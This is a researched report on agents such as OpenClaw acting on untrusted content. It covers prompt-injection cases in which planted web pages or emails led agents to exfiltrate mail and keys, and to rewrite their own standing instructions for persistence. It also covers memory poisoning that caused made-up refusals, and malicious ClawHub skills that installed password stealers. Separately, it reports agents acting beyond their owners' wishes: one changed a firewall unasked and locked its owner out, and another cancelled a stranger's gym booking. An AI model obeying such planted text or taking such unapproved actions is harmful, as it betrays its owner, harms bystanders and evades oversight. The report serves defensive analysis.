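# AI agents that act on untrusted content without human approval: security failures in OpenClaw, Moltbook and other early agent platforms

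## How an agent comes to obey text written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act for its owner, such as by sending an email, running a program, buying something or deleting a file. In early 2026, large numbers of people connected agents to their files, accounts and command lines, and let them read messages, web pages and other agents' posts and act without anyone checking each action. OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on its owner's computer, was the best known of these agents. Moltbook, a social network whose members are agents, soon followed.

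Much of what such an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the owner can write or alter. A language model may act on a request in a web page or an email as though the owner had made it, which engineers call prompt injection. Six national cyber agencies describe it in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as a weakness that agents inherit from their language models. A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer caused by prompt injection, but an agent may have already acted on the injected request, for example by sending an email, before its owner notices.

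### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so an agent needs other software to build its prompts and run its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how that software works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing rules, a list of available tools, notes about the owner's machine and preferences, and finally the owner's request. The model responds with either a message for the owner or a tool call, such as a request to read a file. If it calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

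Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, as Bolin points out. A web page that the agent fetched at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, when the model may be choosing an action unrelated to that page. When the text grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. This text is the agent's context, and the model must infer what its owner wants from it alone.

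### One email among twelve

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns twelve messages. Eleven are ordinary. The twelfth, from a garden centre, advertises half-price tulip bulbs and includes a request that anyone summarising the message do so in rhyme. The software pastes all twelve into the prompt after the owner's request.

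The model's context now holds two requests about how to summarise mail, both in plain English, one from the owner and one from the garden centre. A good summary would either mention that the garden centre asked for a rhyme or omit the request, but the model may instead write the summary in rhyme.

Something very similar seems to have happened in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*, a software developer added a note to a LinkedIn profile asking any AI that read it to address them as "My Lord" and write in Old English. A recruiter's message then arrived in that style. The evidence is an image the developer posted, so the case is only anecdotal. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, records a more serious case from January 2026. When a user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent mail,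 one message in the inbox led it to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. The company treated the report as urgent and fixed the vulnerability.

Agent software does label outside text, such as the garden centre's words, to some extent. Codex gives each item in its starting prompt a role that indicates how much weight the item should carry, and agents in general put tool output inside its own tags. But the tags are just more text in the same stream, and the model has to learn in training to respect them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well four openly available models had learned to do so. It used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whose words the model takes a passage to be. The probes were trained on identical passages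 wrapped in different tags, so that they would learn only the effect of the tags.

The researchers then put text written by users inside the tags for tool output. The probes still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's and never more than 20 per cent of being a tool's, so the wording affected the result more than the tags did. In a further 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a file away. The probes' readings predicted whether the agent would obey. It sent the file in 2 per cent of the trials where the command registered as least like a user's text, and in 70 per cent of those where it registered as most like one. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally.

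A simpler test of how well a model separates instructions from data needs no probes. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building that separation into a model's architecture, uses a protocol from Zverev and colleagues. The protocol has 9,160 pairs, each consisting of a task and the material it applies to, and an unrelated instruction is inserted into one or the other. A model that separates the two well carries out the extra instruction when it is in the task and ignores it when it is in the material. The result is a score, since separation in language models is a matter of degree.

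### Why the database cure does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw that was common in websites for years. A careless site inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types database commands into the name field can get the database to run them. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

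David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. A database engine separates commands from values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from the text so far. Training a model to prefer its owner's instructions helps, as does marking off fetched material, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely. In December 2025, OpenAI also wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web, as Fortune (2025) reported.

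Training has made hidden instructions much less likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from July 2026, when the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each. On average, 0.09 per cent of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, and 19 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and the attackers had tuned them against an older model. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises an experiment in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers revise their attempts against twelve published defences. Most of those defences had originally scored close to perfect, but the revised attacks got through most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The 0.09 per cent rate is therefore encouraging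 about older attacks, but it is not a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives.

### Strangers, owners and deputies

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model will fetch. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The garden centre's email is indirect because its author never interacts with the assistant and need not know that it exists.

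People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, but Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor.

The attacks no longer look much like commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift towards social engineering, in which the attacker makes a request sound legitimate. One example from 2025 was a routine-looking email about a staff restructuring, with a few action items and an assurance that the assistant had permission to carry them out. It worked half the time in testing. A filter that scans for suspicious phrases would find little in such a message, and detecting the lie often requires facts the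 filter doesn't have.

Security engineers called this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

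Every component had followed its rules. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to show which it was using. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. An email assistant fits this description well because it holds the owner's passwords and reads the garden centre's requests.

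Hardy proposed giving the compiler a separate capability for each file, a token that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The user's request would then have carried only the user's rights. This works because the compiler's code can keep two tokens apart. A model that receives both parties' words in one stream cannot reliably keep their requests apart. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do.

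### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

The best-known rule of thumb for finding dangerous agents is Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025. An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out.

An assistant with no access to private data, such as one that handles only public newsletters, can still act on a stranger's request, but it has nothing worth stealing. Blocking untrusted content prevents theft and every other harm from injection, because no stranger's request reaches the assistant. This is the most thorough option but the least practical, since the assistant's purpose is to read incoming mail. If the assistant has no way to send data out, the model may still follow a request to gather the owner's bank letters, but it can't pass them to the stranger.

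Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out by far the easiest element to restrict. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules. Finding every route by which data can leave is harder. Blocking outgoing email is not enough, because an agent that can load an image or display a link can also leak data. In the Superhuman case, data leaked through images from a Google address that the product had allowed.

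A larger gap is that an attack can do serious harm without sending data anywhere, for instance by deleting an inbox or spending the owner's money in a shop the owner already uses. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant in which a calendar invitation or an email could lead it to operate smart-home devices, for instance to unlock a door. Willison accepts the point and praises Meta's Agents Rule of Two for closing the gap. The rule replaces "a way to send data out" with the ability to "change state or communicate externally", and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties in one session.

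The security company Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* offers an even broader version. Its elements are authority (access to privileged systems, sensitive resources or powers tied to someone's identity), exposure (input that an attacker can influence) and action (any effect on the outside world, including irreversible ones). A misled agent without authority has no special powers to misuse. An agent that cannot act can only reach a false conclusion, although an owner who believes its false summary may still act on it.

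This broader version covers the deleted inbox and the unlocked door, but it also covers nearly every agent anyone would want. A coding assistant that reads documentation on the web and edits files has all three elements, as does any assistant that answers mail. Designers can use the narrow trifecta to see which combination to avoid, while Irregular's version mostly helps them decide where to put a check. For an agent that needs all three properties at once, Meta's rule calls for supervision, through human approval or some other reliable means.

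### What human approval adds, and how it disappears

An owner who is asked to approve an action knows what they asked for, independently of anything in the agent's context. If they wanted a summary and the agent proposes forwarding the bank letters to an unfamiliar address, they can refuse, however persuasive the email was. ChatGPT uses this check before sending data. OpenAI says that when its software detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

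Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. To test how people respond to a harmful one, the company paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 per cent when it came after fifty or more other prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a purpose-built environment with nothing of their own to lose, but that would not explain why they refused less often later in the session. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In ordinary work, however, users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented, so people do seem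 to read requests that come rarely and concern something they can judge.

Many owners switch the check off themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts disabled, by Anthropic's count.

Agents like OpenClaw go further, because they work while the owner is away and can't approve each action. A timer called a heartbeat wakes them to carry out standing instructions, typically every thirty minutes to four hours, according to Irregular. The software could hold risky actions until the owner returns, but the owner would then face a long queue of prompts, the condition in which the testers did worst, and the agent would lose most of its usefulness. So the owner grants permission before anyone knows what the agent will read.

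When agents talk to each other, their owners lose whatever control they had left. Each agent's output is untrusted content for the other, and it arrives faster than the two owners could follow. Even an owner who read every message could not control what the other agent had read beforehand. According to Irregular, joining Moltbook amounted to adding one line to the heartbeat's task list, telling the agent to fetch the latest posts and engage with them. The agent can also edit that list. If it copies a stranger's request there, it will read that request every time it wakes, as one of its owner's standing instructions.

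## OpenClaw: an assistant with wide permissions and weak defaults

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a name that drew a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, then OpenClaw three days later because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

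OpenClaw spread very fast. On GitHub, which hosts its code, users can star a project to bookmark it. OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars at the start of February, when McCauley, Schulz and colleagues examined it for the security company HiddenLayer in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (2026). By May it had over 330,000, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). Stars measure interest more than use, but few open-source projects have collected them so quickly.

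### What each part takes on trust

OpenClaw runs the same kind of loop as Codex but adds several parts around it, and each rests on an assumption about who can be trusted.

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the owner's machine or a rented server and passes messages from chat apps to the model. According to its security documentation, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person. It treats anyone who can log in to the gateway as that person, with the same powers. It keeps conversations separate only so that replies go to the right place. Two people who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

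OpenClaw receives messages through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. By default, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code, and the software ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Approval happens once per person, and each approved sender can then direct every tool the agent has. The check also applies only to the person who triggers the agent. If an approved colleague replies to a stranger's post in a group chat, the default settings pass the quoted post to the model along with the reply. The developers classify reports of this as suggestions for stricter settings, because the sender check has worked as intended.

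The model can also read and write files and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By default, commands run directly on the owner's machine without approval. OpenClaw has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, but the owner has to turn it on. The only default limit on file access that McCauley and colleagues found was a request in the standing prompt that the model stay inside its workspace folder unless the owner explicitly asked otherwise. This setup relies on the model choosing to do only what the owner wants.

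The workspace folder holds text files with standing instructions and memories of earlier conversations. It also holds skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks. At the start of each session, the software copies several of these files into the prompt, ahead of anything the owner types. The agent records preferences and new routines by editing these files. The software cannot distinguish lines the owner wrote from other lines, so it treats them all as the owner's.

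One of the files is the heartbeat's task list, which the model works through every 30 minutes by default. Since the owner isn't there to give instructions, the model takes them from the file. A separate scheduling tool lets the agent create its own jobs, which keep running after the conversation that led to them ends.

### How a passing instruction becomes a standing one

In a demonstration, McCauley and colleagues hid an instruction in a web page and had a user ask the agent to summarize the page. The agent followed the instruction and, without asking the user for approval, ran a command that added lines to the heartbeat's task list. From then on, the agent contacted the researchers' server every 30 minutes, collected new tasks and carried them out. One of those tasks sent the researchers all the access keys the user had configured, which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file.

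Closing the web page or starting a new session would not have helped this user, because the new session's prompt would include the altered file. Engineers call this persistence, meaning that an injected instruction outlasts the session in which it arrived. A label marking the web page as untrusted may also be lost in the copying. Irregular points out that entries in the task list are short, which leaves little room to note where a request came from.

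Attacks through an agent's memory can be harder to notice. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, planted a made-up rule in an agent's long-term memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the rule when it refused harmless requests. An owner could easily mistake these refusals for excessive caution by the model. McCauley and colleagues used a hidden instruction to alter the memory file so that the agent wrote in capital letters in every later conversation. An owner would easily notice the capitals, but a subtler change to the same file might go unnoticed for months.

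The agent can change some of the gateway's own settings. The developers had tried to protect the sensitive ones with a handwritten list of settings that the model must not touch, but as the software grew, it gained sensitive settings that nobody had added to the list. OSV's security advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* reports that a manipulated model with access to the settings tool could therefore save unsafe changes, including to how commands run and where credentials go. OpenClaw's documentation describes a much safer design, in which the agent can change only the settings on a short list. If the developers forget to add a new setting to that list, the agent is less capable, but the setting stays protected. The list still includes some settings that shape the prompt.

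McCauley and colleagues compare this with an old security rule that a program should not be able to rewrite the instructions it is executing. They propose putting the instruction files beyond the agent's reach and requiring the owner to approve any change. The agent would learn its owner's habits more slowly, but this looks like a good use of human approval. Changes to standing instructions should be much rarer than shell commands, and an owner who never asked the agent to contact an unfamiliar server every half hour can see at once that something is wrong.

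### Flaws that any server might have

Some of OpenClaw's faults have little to do with language models. The gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but McCauley and colleagues used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find over 17,000 gateways on the open internet. Some owners had presumably changed the setting to reach their assistant from elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Security* documentation acknowledges that the container version accepts outside connections by default, so other owners may have exposed their gateways without choosing to.

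An exposed gateway normally requires a login, so an attacker could not automatically access all 17,000. But the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found that early versions could mistake traffic relayed through an intermediate server for local traffic and skip the login. The company Ethiack reported another flaw that let an attacker run commands on an owner's computer by luring the owner to a malicious web page. The developers fixed both flaws, the second quickly, but McCauley and colleagues found that about a third of the exposed servers were running versions that predated the fix for the flaw Ethiack reported.

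Wang and colleagues cite a report by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an agent running on the user's own computer, even if the agent was not exposed to the internet. According to the report, this could happen during ordinary browsing, without a browser plugin or any explicit action by the user.

An attacker can exploit this kind of flaw without manipulating the model. As with other software bugs, a developer fixes the code and the owner installs the update. But the damage can be greater than in most programs, because someone who gets past the gateway's login controls an agent that can run commands and holds the owner's keys.

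### Warnings on some text and not on the rest

OpenClaw's developers tried to help the model tell a stranger's words from the owner's. When the agent fetches a page with the built-in web tool, the software puts markers around the text and adds a notice that the source is untrusted and the model should not take instructions from it. Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected* examines how consistently version 2026.2.9, released in February, did this. It praises the engineering of the markers but identifies a large gap in their coverage.

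An agent can also fetch a page by running a shell command, and text fetched this way reached the model with no markers and no notice. Many skills tell the agent to fetch data with shell commands, and the Moltbook skill did so for every post the agent read. The software could also add the notice at the start of an automated session, but it did so only when an outside event, such as an incoming email, had triggered the session, and not when a heartbeat had.

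The auditors found a more surprising gap in the remaining check, which covered shell commands. The code contained a strict rule that would have blocked the command Moltbook's skill used, but it applied only to commands that OpenClaw sent directly to the owner's machine or to a paired device. Commands sent to the sandbox were exempt, on the reasonable assumption that the sandbox would contain any damage. OpenClaw sent commands to the sandbox by default, but the sandbox was also switched off by default, so the commands ran on the owner's machine without either protection.

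Owners who noticed this and turned the rule on would have been only partly protected, because it covered only shell commands. An agent could still read a private file with one tool and send the contents out with another.

The auditors worked from the source code and cite the exact lines, so the findings are solid for that version. But OpenClaw changes quickly. Its team counts 106 releases in the 230 days before it began work on version 2.0, about one every two days. The auditors noted that version 2026.2.12 had already closed a smaller gap, in which results from one search provider arrived unmarked. They also described letting commands run without approval as a gap in the code, but the developers later wrote in the security documentation that this is "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience).

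The missing notice may also matter less than the missing approval. If tags influence the models used with OpenClaw as little as they influenced those Ye and colleagues tested, marking every web page would help somewhat, but the models would still follow many hidden instructions. A rule that blocks a command works no matter how convincing the web page is.

### Decisions left to the model

McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer object mainly that OpenClaw leaves nearly every security decision to the language model, including whether to open a private file or run a command.

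OpenClaw's developers agree with much of this. They write in the documentation that prompt injection "is not solved" and that safety instructions in the prompt are "soft guidance only". They advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. They and their critics disagree about how much of this protection the software should provide by default.

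OpenClaw's developers usually close a vulnerability report without action if it shows only a successful prompt injection, with no bypass of a login, policy or sandbox. They have good reason to, since they can't patch a weakness in someone else's language model. But HiddenLayer's heartbeat demonstration didn't need to bypass a sandbox or an approval prompt, because a default installation used neither. On a strict reading of this rule, an attack that ended with the theft of every key would not count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

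A model can also make a bad decision with no attacker involved. Deng and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent for a basic security diagnosis. The agent altered the firewall and restarted services without confirmation, and the machine became unreachable. Each step made some sense given the one before. In August 2026 Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that had been trying to get its owner into a gym class. According to the message, the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent had cancelled the reservation of the first person on the waiting list, moving its owner from fourth place to third. The agent's message is the only evidence that this worked. If it did, a stranger who had never sent the agent anything lost their place.

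Marking untrusted text would not have prevented either incident, and a model that never fell for a hidden instruction could still have caused both. Limiting the agent's actions could have helped in either case. HiddenLayer's researchers recommend asking the owner before each tool call, but Anthropic's study of permission prompts gives reason to doubt that this would work for long. HiddenLayer's researchers also suggest replacing the general command line with separate tools that each do one thing. An agent with a tool to inspect the firewall but none to change it could not have locked its owner out.

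### What users and developers reported

The demonstrations so far show what can go wrong but give little evidence of what people actually ran into. In October 2026, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, examined reports from users and developers. They collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw, written between January and July, from 13 Reddit forums and used two language models to pick out those that might concern security. The models agreed on 1,218 posts, and the researchers kept 162 after reading them. They also collected 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page, where users and developers record faults, and kept 180.

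Two people read each report and matched it to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. A third settled any disagreements. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness in the 342 reports, as one report could contain several. The largest group, with 184 instances, was poor control over who could use the agent or what it was allowed to do. Another 96 involved the exposure of private information, 87 the handling of untrusted input, and 61 unsafe code, often from add-ons. The remaining 93 involved poorly protected keys, network exposure, runaway costs and missing records.

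Nearly all of these weaknesses are older than language models, but the study explains how they change when a model decides what to do. Input handling is the clearest example. In an ordinary program, a badly checked input field usually causes trouble in the part that uses it. An agent may read an email for one purpose and let it influence any later action, so a failure to separate instructions from data can affect every tool. Loose permissions also become riskier, because a program may never use its excess access, whereas a model chooses its own tools and may use a powerful one for a small request.

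An agent can leak private information even when there is no attacker and each step it takes is normal for troubleshooting. The researchers used dummy keys to reconstruct one such case from a Reddit post about a home installation. A user asks the agent to find a fault in a project, and the agent reads configuration files that contain keys. The keys are then in the agent's context and can end up in its reply or a log.

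Add-ons increase the risk because the agent runs them with its own privileges. A small bug can also lead to a large bill when the agent works unattended. One user wrote that an agent had got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Poor records are a bigger problem with agents than with other software because the owner needs to know why the agent acted as well as what it did. Without a record of what the model had read, the owner may be unable to tell whether the agent followed a hidden instruction or simply made a mistake.

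The percentages are a better guide to what people talked about than to how often each problem occurred. A match to the catalogue means that a report described a type of weakness, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit it. Some of the Reddit posts they quote are warnings or second-hand news, such as one about 900 exposed gateways, so a widely discussed flaw could appear in the counts many times.

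The study may also have missed many relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent, or about 360 of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts, which is more than twice as many as the study kept. Akhond and colleagues therefore treat their totals as minimums. I would most trust the finding that the users' complaints and the developers' own records both contain the same kinds of failure that the security companies had demonstrated, because it does not depend on the totals.

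### The case for letting owners choose

Defenders of OpenClaw can fairly reply that its users wanted an assistant with this much power. An assistant that could only read a calendar would be far safer, but few people would have installed it. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), called this the fundamental tension in such systems, because the access that makes an agent interesting also makes it dangerous. He credited the project for its security pages and its efforts to keep users alert, but doubted that most people would fully understand the problems.

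The developers were open about the danger. The setup process displays a warning that the system is insecure. One maintainer, known as Shadow, wrote on Discord that OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely" if you can't run a command line. The documentation states that no setup is perfectly secure and provides a command that checks an installation for risky settings. It also includes a stricter configuration that owners can copy, which prevents the agent from running shell commands.

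A newer version of the documentation calls the defaults "conservative", which is a fair description of the limits on who can reach the agent. The gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine, and strangers who send a message get a pairing code. But the defaults are much less conservative about what the agent can do once it is running. According to the same page, an agent with messaging tools can by default send messages across conversations and chat services, which gives it a way to pass on private data. The developers also warn that strict rules about senders do not stop indirect injection.

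A warning also helps only if the owner can act on it. McCauley and colleagues found that the settings page in the version they tested showed the web-fetching tool as switched off when it was on. An owner who had read all the advice and checked that page would have wrongly concluded that the tool was off. The argument that owners make an informed choice also becomes weaker as the audience widens, and the project set out to widen its audience with its next major version.

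### What version 2.0 changed

The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a release. The announcement, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, is mostly about making the software easier to install and use. Its first example is an assistant that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a message about homework. Most parents who would like such an assistant would probably not pass Shadow's command-line test.

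Several changes address the earlier faults. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the setup program now stops a network installation that would expose the gateway without a login. TechSpot lists four more changes. The software masks any password or key the agent needs so that it never enters the chat history or the model's context, which should prevent the kind of accidental leak that Akhond and colleagues reconstructed. Owners can see where a plugin comes from before they install it. The release also adds file access restricted to the workspace, and one-time approvals that expire if an automated task starts to behave differently. This last change addresses persistence, because an owner's approval of a harmless routine no longer covers what someone later turns it into.

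Sandboxing is still off by default, according to TechSpot. Users therefore don't have the main barrier between a manipulated model and the rest of the computer unless they know to turn it on.

Version 2.0 also lets several people work with one agent in shared cloud sessions. An owner or administrator decides whether each person can read, suggest changes or take part directly. The developers say these controls are not a security boundary, and Pogorelec notes that access can briefly appear to remain after an owner has withdrawn it. Families and teams who trust one another may find this acceptable, but the original design assumed one trusted person per gateway, which is easy to forget when inviting others to a session.

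## Harm through shared software: the ClawHub skill store and the Cline release

An OpenClaw owner who keeps strangers out of the chat may still install a skill that a stranger wrote. Most owners find skills on ClawHub, the project's public store, so one harmful skill can reach many machines. An attacker can also reach many machines by tampering with a program that people already install. In early 2026, criminals uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub that led to password-stealing software, and someone published an unauthorised release of the coding assistant Cline that quietly installed OpenClaw.

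### Why a skill's instructions work like code

A skill's instructions are in a single text file, as the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) explains. Many skills have no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers 238,180 skills from three stores and GitHub. It reports scripts in 44 per cent of ClawHub's skills and in no more than 16 per cent of those from any other source.

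A skill can contain written instructions, like a program's manual, but the model can carry them out as soon as the agent loads the skill, with all the permissions of the agent's owner. If a recipe skill says to save each recipe in a notes folder, the agent creates the file. If it also says to upload the whole notes folder to a website, the agent may do that too. An antivirus program looking for harmful code would miss that instruction because it is written in ordinary English.

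Skills also differ from web pages and emails because the owner wants the agent to follow them. A model that ignored every instruction in a web page would still follow a skill, so someone has to check the skill before the agent loads it.

In early 2026 hardly anyone checked the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill store. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports no evidence that any security tool scanned the store. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first harmful skill within minutes. Many harmful skills had their malicious instructions in plain text in the opening paragraph.

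Users could see how many times a skill had been downloaded, and many took a high number as a sign of safety. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the login flaw in early versions of OpenClaw, showed that the number could be faked. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and used a script to add 4,000 false downloads. Anyone who used the skill saw a message that O'Reilly had harmlessly hacked them, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

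Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the network company Cisco, later ran this skill with OpenClaw. Their scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill instructed the agent to send data to the skill author's server without the user noticing, and to bypass its safety guidelines so that it would not ask first. They call the skill "functionally malware" and cite its top ranking in the store as proof that malicious people can manufacture popularity, but don't mention that it was a researcher's experiment. Their test is good evidence that OpenClaw would carry out such instructions, but not that criminals were already writing them.

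### The ClawHavoc campaign

Criminals had already put malicious skills on ClawHub by the beginning of February, when the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills in the store and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributes 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

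The attackers offered skills that OpenClaw users were likely to want. More than a hundred were supposedly cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers. Others were supposedly for summarising YouTube videos, following share prices, connecting to Gmail or updating software. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

The documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites listed a helper program that the user had to install first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, documents and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Windows version recorded keystrokes, among other things.

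Koi describes this as an old trick on a human reader, who downloaded the program or pasted a command into a terminal. Trend Micro, another security company, examined 39 skills that largely overlapped with Koi's list and found that the agent could take these steps itself. It read the skill, visited the website named there and, depending on the model, ran the installation command. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped. The older GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro does not report how many trials it ran, so it is hard to know how consistently either model behaved this way.

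The malware then displayed a fake dialogue box asking for the Mac's password, so the attackers still needed to deceive a human. macOS also rejected the file in a security check, and a prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Either warning could have alerted the user, although OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission.

Human approval is a weaker check here than it was for the forwarded bank letters, where the owner knew what the task required. An owner who has just installed a YouTube summariser doesn't know which helper programs it needs, and the only explanation came from the attacker, through their own assistant.

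With a few skills, the attacker didn't need to persuade anyone after installation. Koi found two that did search a prediction market, but a line deep in the code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the agent ran a search. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the file containing the agent's keys to an outside address.

### What the counts measure

Koi sells protection against this kind of software, but OpenSourceMalware separately counted 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. That account had published 28 copies of the same automatic updater under slightly different names. VPN Central gives a later total of 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts. The counts therefore indicate how likely someone browsing the store was to come across a malicious skill, but there were far fewer attackers than skills.

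Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware counted the people who had lost anything. The account with 354 skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but O'Reilly had already shown how easily an author could inflate a skill's download count.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the store had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had quickly fallen from about 12 per cent to under 8.

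### Vulnerable skills and malicious ones

A much larger percentage also circulated that February, from a survey that had found a security vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 31,132 skills. Chang and colleagues cited it when they introduced Cisco's skill scanner. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the surveyed skills came from two other stores, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, so the figure doesn't describe ClawHub.

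The 26 per cent figure doesn't measure malice either. A skill is vulnerable if somebody could exploit a weakness in it, even if its author meant no harm. For example, a careless author might write a skill that saves videos and puts each video's title into a shell command without checking it. A stranger could then upload a video with a command in its title. The survey also counted signs of prompt injection and data theft as vulnerabilities, so the figure presumably includes some malicious skills, but we can't tell how many from the percentage alone.

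Results from automated scanners vary too much to settle the matter. In the data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected in March 2026, OpenClaw's own scanner had flagged 42 per cent of the ClawHub skills it examined, and VirusTotal 36 per cent. On Skills.sh, a store that links to projects on GitHub, three other scanners had each flagged between 4 and 14 per cent. The researchers added two more tools and compared all five on 27,111 Skills.sh skills. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

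Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of the alarms were false because the scanners read each skill in isolation. For example, a skill that handles passwords may look alarming unless the scanner can see that it belongs to a password manager's project. The researchers sampled 2,887 cases that two tools had both flagged as serious, and used a language model to compare each skill with the surrounding documentation and code. Only 15 cases, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious.

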